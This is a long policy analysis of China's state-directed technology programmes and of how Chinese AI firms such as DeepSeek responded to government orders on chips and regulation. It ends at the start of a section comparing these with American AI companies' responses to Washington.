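The bomb programme had a short list of goals. *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024) reviewed the main policy documents and commentaries and found no public evidence that the new system has such a list. Other researchers had identified about 50 priority technologies, too many for the state to concentrate resources heavily on any of them. Data on research funding, investment, publications and patents showed no clear priorities either. A secret list may exist, since the government never published its science plan for 2021–35. But if the state were concentrating money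 on a few civilian technologies, the funding data would probably show some sign of it.

Cheung is more impressed by the system. The Chinese government has set up about two dozen groups in which a large state-owned company leads universities, laboratories and private firms in work on a technology such as industrial software. In 2018 a state newspaper listed 35 "chokepoint" technologies that foreigners controlled, and by 2023 Chinese media counted only 14. Groenewegen-Lau doubts that state-owned companies and old state laboratories, which tend to be conservative, are the right organizations to lead innovation.

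Removing a technology from such a list also doesn't mean that anyone uses the Chinese version. *The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of ballpoint pen tips. In 2015 China's premier complained that the country had to import them. The government spent over $20 million on the problem, and two years later a state steel company announced that it had found a solution. In 2023 China's imports of pen tips were still growing.

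### Made in China 2025

In May 2015 China's government announced Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade ten industries, including information technology, aircraft, robots and electric vehicles. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, tested whether the plan helped the firms that took part. The government never published a list of those firms, so Branstetter and Li searched annual reports for the plan's name. Of the 1,657 listed manufacturers they studied, 718 mentioned it.

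They then compared changes over time at firms in the plan with changes at other firms. If productivity rose by 6 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second, the estimated effect of the plan would be 1 percentage point. The table gives their main estimates for 2011–18, with 95 per cent ranges calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
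| Subsidies for innovation | +20% | +4% to +38% |
| All subsidies | −10% | −23% to +7% |
| Research spending as a share of sales | +0.45 points | +0.14 to +0.77 points |
| Sales per worker | −2.6% | −6.1% to +1.0% |
| Total factor productivity | +1.1% | −2.4% to +4.7% |

A study of Made in China 2025 found that firms in the plan spent more on research but did not become measurably more productive. It also found no clear rise in patents or profits. Extending the data to 2021 gave much the same results, as did the version published in 2024, which SCCEI's *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More* summarizes.

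These results rule out a large early gain in productivity at the average firm, but not a gain of 3 or 4 per cent. They are weak evidence about state support in general, because firms in the plan received no more subsidy in total than the others. The study mostly tests what happens when officials earmark more of a firm's subsidy for innovation. It leaves out unlisted companies and would not detect any benefit that spread equally to firms outside the plan.

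Branstetter and Li studied subsidies more broadly with Ren, in work quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Chinese Industrial Policy is Failing* (2022). They found that subsidies tended to go to less productive firms, which then fell further behind. This could be because subsidies make firms complacent or because officials help firms already in decline.

### What industrial policy costs

No official figures exist for the cost of China's industrial policy. *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), uses company accounts and land sales to estimate it at about 4 per cent of GDP a year, or roughly $700 billion at the economy's recent size. The estimate includes cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land. *The hidden costs of China's industrial policy*, the economists' summary of their paper, reprinted in NewsDay, reports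 that manufacturers paid at least two-thirds less for land than other buyers within a kilometre did.

Most of this 4 per cent is a transfer from the state to firms, and the firms may put it to good use. To estimate the waste, the economists compared how much revenue more than 300,000 firms earned from their workers, machines and materials. If a million yuan of these inputs earns 1.3 million in one industry and 1.1 million in another, moving some of them to the first industry would raise output. Subsidies seem to keep too many inputs in favoured industries, while trade barriers and regulations protect firms that then produce too little. The economists estimate that these policies lower productivity across the economy by 1.2 per cent and GDP by up to 2 per cent.

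This is a modest loss for a government that believes its security is at stake. The model measures only economic efficiency, so it excludes the value of having a chip industry that could survive an embargo. The estimates also assume that unlisted firms get as much help as listed ones, which may overstate the help they get, and exclude state funds' investments in companies.

Part of the waste comes from local governments backing the same industries. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) found that Beijing took more control of industrial policy from 2013 and that local governments then followed its priorities more closely. It also found overcapacity across whole industries. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* reports that firms had lower revenue, profits and productivity in cities that imitated other cities' policies. A signal from Beijing can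 therefore mobilize dozens of cities quickly, but many of them will invest in the same industries.

The Chinese government has less money for technology programmes than it used to. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, finds that direct subsidies, tax breaks and state purchases have levelled off or fallen since about 2022. The government now relies more on investment funds and on requirements that firms and banks must meet at their own expense. DiPippo and colleagues credit China's system as a whole with impressive gains in technology and manufacturing, but warn that central control may suppress the local experiments behind earlier successes, and that firms gain by looking loyal as well as by performing well.

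### Electric cars, airliners and chips

Averages across thousands of firms hide large differences between industries. VoxChina's *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?* cites research showing that state support had powerful effects on electric vehicles and shipbuilding. Kennedy compares several industries that Chinese leaders have favoured for decades:

| | Electric cars | Airliners | Advanced chips |
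|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated state support | $231 billion, 2009–23 | No comparable total | $142 billion, 2014–23 |
| Main producers | Many private firms | One state-owned company | A few state-backed manufacturers |
| Chances to learn | Millions of cars a year | 16 C919 jets delivered by the end of 2024 | Many chips, but no access to the best machines |
| Result | About half of Chinese car sales in 2024 | Years late, with mostly foreign components | Two to three generations behind the leader |

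Support for electric cars averaged $15 billion a year and support for chips $14 billion. The two figures come from different organizations and may not count the same things, but a lack of money is unlikely to explain why chips did worse.

The Chinese state's first plan for its car industry failed. From the 1980s it paired large state-owned companies with foreign carmakers, expecting the state-owned companies to learn enough to design their own models, but they came to depend on their partners instead. China's success in cars owes something to private companies such as BYD and Geely, which entered the industry despite rules meant to keep them out and which the government accepted only after they had done well.

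In the mid-2000s the Chinese government turned to electric cars, partly at the urging of Wan Gang, a science minister who had worked as an engineer at Audi. About four-fifths of the $231 billion in state support went to buyers through rebates and a sales-tax exemption, so companies received most of their support only if people bought their cars. State support per car fell from about $13,900 in 2018 to $4,800 in 2023. The government also let Tesla open a factory in Shanghai without a Chinese partner, to put pressure on domestic firms.

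The state was patient but not especially fast. Electric cars took almost 20 years from the change of policy to reach half of sales. Foreign carmakers also had the basic technology, but they hesitated because they were making good profits from petrol engines.

China's state-owned manufacturer COMAC had a well-known design to follow when it began work on the C919 airliner in 2008, but it delivered the first one in December 2022, several years late. A jet engine depends on knowledge that engineers gain from thousands of hours of testing, and much of it is not written down for others to copy. Car companies can sell a flawed model and improve the next one, but a serious crash could end COMAC's hopes of selling abroad.

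### The chip fund and a factory that never opened

China adopted its first policy for the chip industry in 1994, and early efforts achieved little. In 2014 it created a national chip fund that buys stakes in companies. The first two rounds together raised about 343 billion yuan, and a third round in 2024 raised a similar amount.

China's results in chipmaking are mixed. SMIC, China's leading manufacturer of chips that other firms design, ranked third in the world by revenue in mid-2025. YMTC, which makes memory chips, has come fairly close to its South Korean rivals. But on SMIC's advanced production lines, reportedly only 20 to 40 per cent of chips work, compared with 90 per cent at the Taiwanese leader TSMC. Kennedy classes advanced chips as a failure but accepts that China has made real progress.

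Export controls make it difficult to judge the policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan, which make many of the machines, to adopt controls too. Without these controls SMIC would probably be closer to TSMC. But Kennedy also thinks American pressure since 2018 made China speed up.

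Corruption was another problem. In July 2022 Chinese authorities announced an investigation of Ding Wenwu, who ran the national fund, and they investigated several other executives connected with it. In 2025 a court gave Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, a suspended death sentence for corruption. DiPippo and colleagues think that tighter supervision alone won't fix state investment funds, because political choices and short deadlines are part of how the funds work.

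Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC), a chipmaker in Wuhan, shows how badly officials could misjudge a project. Its founders had no experience making chips, but in 2017 they persuaded a district government to back a factory with a planned cost of 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion). They hired a famous former TSMC executive and held a ceremony for the arrival of a Dutch lithography machine, which the company soon used as collateral for a bank loan. In 2020 the district admitted the project was short of money. HSMC dismissed its staff in early 2021 without ever selling a chip.

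In the terms of Maskin and Xu's survey, this was more a failure of screening than a soft budget constraint. Officials could not tell a good chip project from a bad one, but they stopped paying after about three years.

### The state as a customer for AI

State demand has a better record in AI, at least in facial recognition. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and 28,023 police and security contracts involving them. A company that analyses video for the police gets access to large numbers of faces, which it can also use to train software for shops.

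Contracts also bring money and connections, so the economists had to separate the effects of these from the effect of the data. They compared companies whose first contract came from a city with many surveillance cameras per person with those whose first came from a city with few. Over three years, the companies with access to more data released about two more commercial products than the others. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts.

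In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied why police bought facial-recognition AI. Local police bought more of it after protests, and the technology seems to have made later protests less likely. Two years after its first contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had released about 49 per cent more software than otherwise expected. It was also three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts did not appear to suffer.

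Both studies count products without measuring their quality, and most of the products were small advances on existing ones. The researchers used software to sort products into commercial and government ones, and it was right only about 72 per cent of the time. Still, the evidence that government contracts helped companies sell to other customers is fairly convincing. The companies bid for this work, so the evidence does not show how they would respond if the government ordered them to do it.

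It is also unclear how far these results apply to today's leading AI models. Karpa and colleagues thought surveillance data might put China ahead if progress depended more on large datasets than on new ideas. But language models learn mainly from text and code, which companies can collect without a police contract. Surveillance video may matter more for robots and for drones that choose their own targets.

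### The crackdown of 2020–22

The Chinese state can also discourage the companies it relies on. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, founder of the internet company Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have raised at least $34 billion, a record at the time. Ma then disappeared from public view for almost three months.

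Regulators then fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). They ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app days after the company listed in New York, and the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects. These were orders to stop, and companies obeyed them almost immediately.

Alibaba's shares lost about 80 per cent of their value between late October 2020 and late October 2022, while the Nasdaq index ended the period only slightly lower. In 2023 Ant bought back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, a quarter of what investors had expected at the listing.

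The effect on new companies is harder to measure. The Chinese database IT Juzi listed 51,302 start-ups founded in 2018 and only 1,202 founded in 2023, according to the Financial Times. But such databases often add a company only when it raises money, years after it was founded, so their counts for recent years are always too low. Official registrations of new companies of all kinds rose to about 10 million in 2023.

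Economists Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol, Di Zhou and Feng Zhu made a more careful comparison, using the antitrust guidelines for online platforms that China issued in early 2021. Venture investment and the number of new firms fell in platform-related industries relative to other industries. Some of the money may have moved to those other industries, which would make the gap larger than the loss to the whole economy. Total venture investment in China rose to a record of about $130 billion in 2021, as investors turned to chips, biotechnology and other fields the government favoured. It fell sharply in 2022, when China also faced lockdowns and a worldwide fall in technology investment.

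The crackdown therefore seems to have hurt the companies and industries it targeted and pushed some capital towards the state's priorities. It didn't stop people from starting AI companies: DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the best-known Chinese developers, date from 2023. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether their founders and investors would have taken bigger risks if they hadn't seen what happened to Ant.

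### Programmes in the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. Copying it would give Soviet users a large library of existing programs and replace a range of incompatible machines. Some leading Soviet designers objected because their own best computer, the BESM-6, was good and they wanted to develop it further.

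The first Soviet-bloc copies of IBM computers appeared in 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Factories in the bloc eventually made thousands of them, so the programme delivered working computers. But Soviet engineers spent years reconstructing old designs while IBM developed new ones, and state support for original Soviet designs shrank.

The same Japanese ministry ran projects to catch up with foreign firms and projects to overtake them. From 1976 to 1980 it organized five electronics companies to improve how memory chips were made. The project cost about 70 billion yen, and the state paid less than half. The companies knew roughly what they had to achieve, because they were trying to match IBM. By the mid-1980s Japanese firms made most of the world's memory chips, though the companies' own heavy investment probably contributed more than the project did.

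In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers that used many processors at once to reason by rules of logic. The project spent about 54 billion yen over ten years. Its engineers built working machines, but few people wanted them because ordinary computers had become cheap and fast, and the most successful AI later came from neural networks, which learn from examples. The project kept to the approach it had chosen at the start. American companies also lost money on specialized AI computers in the 1980s, but others in the American industry were trying different approaches.

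By 1987 American chipmakers had fallen behind, and fourteen of them formed Sematech, a research consortium that received about $100 million a year from the Defense Department and a similar amount from its members. Sematech first planned to develop manufacturing processes, but its members were rivals and did not want to share their best methods, so it helped their equipment suppliers instead. American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in the early 1990s.

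Sematech's part in this recovery is uncertain. American firms also benefited from the growth of the microprocessor market, which they dominated, and from South Korean competition with Japan in memory chips. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that Sematech's members cut their own research spending by about 9 per cent. That suggests they avoided some duplicated work, though public money may also have replaced private money.

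### Does catching up explain the results?

If state programmes succeeded mainly because they had a known design to follow, they would do well at catching up and badly at anything new, whatever the regime. Japan's two projects fit this pattern best. They shared a country, a ministry and several companies, so regime type can't explain why only one worked. China's bomb and electric cars fit too, since other countries had already shown that both were possible.

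State-directed programmes do not always catch up when they have a foreign product to imitate. China's airliner and advanced chip programmes and the Soviet computer programme all had one, and all remained behind. Regime type can't explain why some Chinese industries did better than others, because the same party governed all of them.

Differences in how quickly and cheaply engineers could learn from their mistakes explain more of these cases. Carmakers sold millions of vehicles and competed for buyers, while COMAC made a handful of jets for airlines that would have preferred Boeing or Airbus. Access to foreign suppliers also mattered. Groenewegen-Lau describes a related weakness in China, which is good at early research and mass production but struggles to turn new inventions into products. Its firms tend to leave risky basic research to the state, and its universities often work on things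 that industry doesn't need.

The Apollo programme is the clearest evidence that state programmes can succeed at more than catching up. In 1961, when nobody had landed people on the Moon, President John F. Kennedy made doing so a national goal. The United States achieved it in eight years, at a cost of about $25 billion. The goal was easy to check, and the physics was well understood. NASA kept control of the overall design and hired private firms to build most of the equipment.

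The Soviet government approved its own landing programme only in 1964. It split the money and authority among rival designers, and its Moon rocket failed in all four test flights. The liberal-market state had the more unified command in this case. It also spent far more, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the two systems could have done with equal budgets.

Because these programmes are famous rather than randomly sampled, counting their successes and failures would prove little. They suggest that a party-state performs best when another country has already shown what works, engineers can test their attempts cheaply, and many firms compete for the reward. Facial recognition met all three conditions, because researchers had published the basic methods before the police contracts. If Chinese firms caught up with the best American AI developers, the government could no longer use a leader's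 results to decide what to fund. It would have to choose among untested designs itself, as Japan's ministry did in 1982, or pay for several at once.

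## How Chinese AI firms have responded to state orders

In 2025 Chinese officials urged companies to switch to Huawei's Ascend AI chips before the chips had proved good enough to train a leading model. American export controls kept Nvidia's best AI chips out of China, and Huawei, the country's largest designer of AI chips, offered Ascend as a domestic alternative.

Firms' responses to this push and to three other demands differed a great deal:

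| Demand | Type | Time firms took | Result and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and register chatbots before public release, August 2023 | Stop | None | Some launches months late |
| Use Huawei chips for DeepSeek's next model, early 2025 | Produce | A few months to try, up to 22 months to deliver | Training failed and the model was late; service to customers works |
| Cancel orders for an Nvidia chip, September 2025 | Stop | Days | Less computing power |
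| Undo Meta's purchase of Manus, April 2026 | Stop | Unclear | A lost $2 billion sale |

### DeepSeek's failed training run

DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, became famous in January 2025 when it released R1, a model trained on Nvidia chips. On 17 February its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting between President Xi Jinping and technology executives. At the meeting, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that recent breakthroughs had eased his own worries about chips. Ren said he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

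After R1's success, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its successor, R2, on Ascend chips, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited by the Financial Times in August 2025. Tom's Hardware summarizes the story in *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model*. The advice was not a legal order, but few founders would have ignored it after the government cancelled Ant's listing. DeepSeek had planned to launch R2 in May, so it must have started within about four months of R1's release.

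DeepSeek's training runs on Huawei chips kept failing. The chips were unstable, the connections between them were slow, and Huawei's software had gaps. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's data centres, but no run fully succeeded. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model for users).

Chip failures disrupt training much more than inference. In training, thousands of chips work on the same calculation and exchange results after each step, so one failed chip can stop them all. In inference, a failed chip interrupts only the requests that it and its neighbours are handling. Suppose a training cluster has 10,000 chips and needs ten minutes to restart after a failure. If each chip fails once in 1,000 days, the cluster stops every 2.4 hours and loses about 7 per cent of its time. If each fails once in 100 days, it stops every 14 minutes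 and loses about 70 per cent.

R2 was due in May and had still not appeared in August. A person familiar with the project blamed the delay mainly on the Ascend failures, but an earlier report attributed it to a shortage of Nvidia chips, which American controls had helped to cause. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much each contributed.

The chipmaker's head had given Xi an optimistic account, which may have made the switch look easier than it was, though the reporting does not connect the two. Officials did let DeepSeek change course, however. Within months, either they had evidently learned of the problems or DeepSeek felt free to act on them.

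### A working service on Huawei chips

DeepSeek kept working with Huawei, and by June 2026 it had adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. On 30 September the two companies announced programming tools they had developed together, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). On 20 October DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve its models, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026).

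On 1 December DeepSeek published the version of this code that it runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. In a two-hour sample reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of the answer.

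That speed is less remarkable than it looks. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2 per cent of the input. This can happen, for example, when users ask several questions about one long document. The chips therefore had to read only about 2,800 new tokens per request. Each chip processed some 26,000 new tokens a second, or 930,000 if stored tokens are included. Still, the chips were running a commercial service with real customers.

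The government's push looks like a mistake for training but a slow success for inference. Huawei's Ascend chips weren't ready to train R2 in early 2025, and DeepSeek, a leading company, lost months trying. The push did make the chips useful for inference, though that took up to 22 months. This success probably did not depend on the failed training runs. If officials had asked only for inference at first, DeepSeek and Huawei could have done much the same software work without delaying R2.

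The government had a reasonable case for applying some pressure. Most inference software was written for Nvidia chips, and Chu (2026) wrote in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that adapting it to Ascend meant "high barriers and slow returns". A company in a close race would naturally put off such work, even if it would benefit the whole industry.

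But DeepSeek also had its own reasons to work with Huawei. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade in which a leading laboratory shows that Huawei's chips work, and DeepSeek gets computing power it cannot buy elsewhere. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. According to another Phoenix article, *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), a person close to DeepSeek described work with Huawei's Ascend and other domestic chips as one of the company's priorities for 2026.

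Other Chinese companies have made similar progress with inference, though training the largest models remains harder. Zhipu, another model developer, says it ran GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on 100,000 domestic chips during a trial in which the model processed 62 trillion tokens. When SenseTime released a small model on 17 November, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. Chen (2026) reports both cases in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, an article for the Global Times, which has an incentive to present them favorably. Chen also quotes an analyst who doubts that cooperation between chipmakers and model developers will soon close China's computing gap.

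### Giving up American chips

Officials got much quicker results when they told companies to stop buying. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and to cancel their orders. Several companies that had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips told their suppliers within days to halt the work.

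The pressure continued into 2026. Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that Beijing was stopping companies from buying advanced American chips they could legally have bought, to steer them towards Huawei. Beijing was still blocking Nvidia imports in November, according to New York Times reporting summarized in the technology newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

But some companies kept using Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and these were vital to training Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. Other chips reached China illegally. Chinese companies and the military hold restricted Nvidia chips worth $10 billion, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

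The government could stop a purchase at home within days, but it did not get every company to train on domestic chips. It may have tolerated the use of foreign data centres because a ban would have set back the companies it wanted to succeed.

### Beijing's orders or Washington's?

Chinese companies might have turned to Huawei even without pressure from Beijing, because the American government was also cutting off their supply of American chips. The two causes are hard to separate, but they were not always present at the same time.

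The first major American export controls, in October 2022, limited the processing power of chips sold to China and the speed of the connections between them. Nvidia quickly produced chips with slower connections, the A800 and H800, which were legal to sell. CSIS reports that American officials understood this loophole by December 2022 but closed it only in October 2023. In the 12 months before that change, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model before R1, on H800s.

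The following comparison is rough, because Huawei's chips also improved over these years:

| | Good Nvidia chips legal to buy | Good Nvidia chips restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker pressure from Beijing | 2022–23: companies bought them in bulk | 2023–24: companies bought weaker versions, smuggled chips or rented them abroad |
| Stronger pressure from Beijing | 2025–26: companies gave up some legal purchases | 2025–26: DeepSeek adapted to Huawei; others still rented Nvidia chips abroad |

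The left-hand column is the best evidence that Beijing's orders mattered, because American law allowed the purchases in both periods, yet companies cancelled purchases in the second. The right-hand column suggests that, in response to American controls alone, companies first looked for other ways to get Nvidia chips. But without those controls, Beijing would have had less reason to promote Huawei so urgently, and DeepSeek could have bought enough Nvidia chips to recover faster from its failed training runs.

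On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect four days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

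Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies when total processing performance across linked data centres exceeds 12 million units. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, rates about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model.

Companies reacted within days. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of its next models, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Nvidia also stopped shipping chips to China, including some the US government had approved.

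These events came too late to explain DeepSeek's service on Huawei chips. The company had released its software for Ascend in October, before the rule, and must have started the work much earlier. But if more Chinese companies move to Huawei chips in 2027, it would be wrong to attribute the change entirely to Beijing's orders.

Chinese developers have also used distillation, training their models partly on the answers of American ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic have policed this much more strictly since September. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. Slower Chinese progress in 2027 could therefore have at least three causes besides how well Chinese officials perform.

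### How many chips Huawei can supply

Satellite pictures of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, give an idea of how far China's domestic chips can replace foreign ones. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used the cooling equipment outside the buildings to estimate how much power the computers could use. They found four buildings suited to AI, including one not yet running, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.

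Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, probably holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, according to an estimate based on Huawei's chip sales. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, partly because American companies spend much more on data centres.

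Chips rented abroad are a much larger source of computing power. According to an October estimate in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, or 12 times Horinger's capacity, and were on course for 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Huawei's whole output for 2026 would not replace them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's newest chip has about half the processing power of an H100, so 1.5 million of them would equal about 750,000 H100s. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's new chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That would add the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s,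 roughly as much processing power as Horinger has.

Beijing can tell companies to use Huawei chips, but it cannot quickly increase the supply of good ones. Somala and Bye attribute this largely to export controls on the machines that make advanced chips, and doubt that China will produce its own versions of those machines before 2030. The shortage is therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies are slow to obey or that central direction works badly.

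### Manus and foreign access to Chinese models

In December 2025 Meta paid $2 billion for Manus, which makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Manus's founders had started the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine the deal, and in April 2026 regulators ordered the companies to undo it. Lin writes that China had never before used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed acquisition.

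Beijing took about four months to decide, which was slow compared with the cancellation of Ant's listing. It also acted after the sale, which made the order harder to carry out because, even if Meta returns the shares and Manus returns the money, Meta's engineers will still know what they learned about how the product works.

The order also applied to a foreign buyer, Meta, which Chinese officials could not direct as they would a domestic company. They had some influence over it because Chinese advertisers provided about a tenth of its revenue in 2024. The case is better evidence of how far Beijing is willing to go than of how quickly companies comply. Its main effect may be on other founders. Lin thinks every Chinese founder building for foreign markets now expects the government to step in eventually. Some may respond by leaving China sooner.

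A few months later, on 8 July, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that Beijing appeared to be moving towards a broader limit. It would restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, much as Washington had recently done with American ones.

The government seems not to have imposed a general ban by early December. iFlytek published its Spark-X2.6 model for anyone to use in October, and DeepSeek publicly released its Ascend code on 1 December. The government may have dropped the idea or privately asked companies to hold back their strongest models, which outsiders would find hard to detect. If it wants a limit, it has to act before companies publish their weights.

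### Growing under regulation

Chinese companies need permission to release a chatbot to the public. Under a rule that took effect in August 2023, they must register the model and test it with thousands of questions on politically or socially sensitive subjects, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable to the authorities. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August.

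Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on chatbots and turned to industrial uses of AI. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that China nevertheless largely caught up with the United States while it had the world's most burdensome AI rules. Sheehan thinks capital, researchers and computing power matter far more than regulation. The same advantages have helped American companies regain some of their lead over the past year.

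This is good evidence that the rules were not crippling, but they may still have done harm. Nobody knows how far Chinese companies would have got without them, or what the companies that gave up might have built. The rules restricted public release more than research, so engineers could keep improving a model while they waited for approval.

According to Sheehan, Chinese regulators had only a crude understanding of AI in 2022. After years of designing tests with companies and checking the results, they understood it much better, and their enforcement became simpler and more reasonable. Officials with that experience would probably recognize an AI emergency sooner and make more realistic demands. Officials in a liberal-market state can gain the same experience, and Sheehan notes that a small American government centre has tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic.

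### Competition and the state

Lin, a former CIA analyst, thinks American officials overestimate how much of China's AI industry follows a plan. About 5,100 companies compete in it, and the fiercest rivalry has little to do with orders from Beijing. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices within days. Two years later DeepSeek permanently lowered the price of V4-Pro by 75 per cent. Companies also offer millions to hire each other's researchers, who can change jobs easily because the whole industry is within a two-hour flight.

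More than 30 provincial governments support their own preferred companies, sometimes against Beijing's priorities. Anhui province's AI plan justifies its investments by competition with other regions rather than national security. In 2025 the central government began a campaign against excessive competition and asked companies to compete on quality instead of price. DeepSeek's price cut a year later suggests that the campaign had limited success and that Beijing's control over AI companies is limited.

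Competition may also explain why Chinese companies publish so many models for others to download. Lin argues that publishing them was one of the few ways to survive in a brutal home market. By one count, Chinese models made up 17.1 per cent of worldwide model downloads, slightly more than the American share of 15.9 per cent.

Lin's examples show that the companies respond very quickly to each other, though changing a price is much easier than changing chips. The examples don't measure how much of China's technical progress came from competition. The provinces are also an awkward example of market forces, since their governments are part of the party-state and spend public money. Their rivalry does show that the party-state is less unified than it looks from abroad.

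Lin supplies much of the evidence for the opposing case, which is also strong. Under China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), party bodies are to take "extraordinary measures" to make the country more self-reliant in technology. The plan also starts a programme, "AI+", to spread AI through strategic industries. It applies the new whole-of-nation system to AI and provides money as well as instructions.

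DeepSeek has moved closer to the state. It once refused all outside investment, partly to keep its global plans free of Beijing's influence. By June 2026 it was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion (about 50 billion yuan), with the state-backed National AI Fund as the lead investor. That total is not far short of the 60 billion yuan in the state's dedicated AI fund, although other investors would provide some of the money. If the government owned a share of DeepSeek, it might not need to give the company formal orders.

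Lin thinks DeepSeek sought state-backed investors mainly because they could provide access to chips, not because it wanted to follow the government. If so, American export controls have strengthened Beijing's influence over its AI companies, because a company that depends on Huawei and state-backed data centres is much less able to ignore official advice than one that can buy chips anywhere.

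## How American AI firms have responded to government demands

In February 2026 Anthropic was much freer to refuse its government than DeepSeek was. It could buy the best American chips, its sales were running at about $14 billion a year, and its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million. These are the clearest cases of American officials pressing AI companies that year:

| Demand | Type | Company's response | Result |
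|---|---|---|---|
| Let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes, 24 February | Produce | Anthropic refused within two days | The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months |
| Withdraw Anthropic's two strongest models, 12 June | Stop | Complied the same day | Models back on 1 July |
| Limit the release of GPT-5.6, late June | Stop | OpenAI complied before release | Only vetted users at first |
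| Reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, November | Neither | The board agreed within days | Back in office on 23 November |

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

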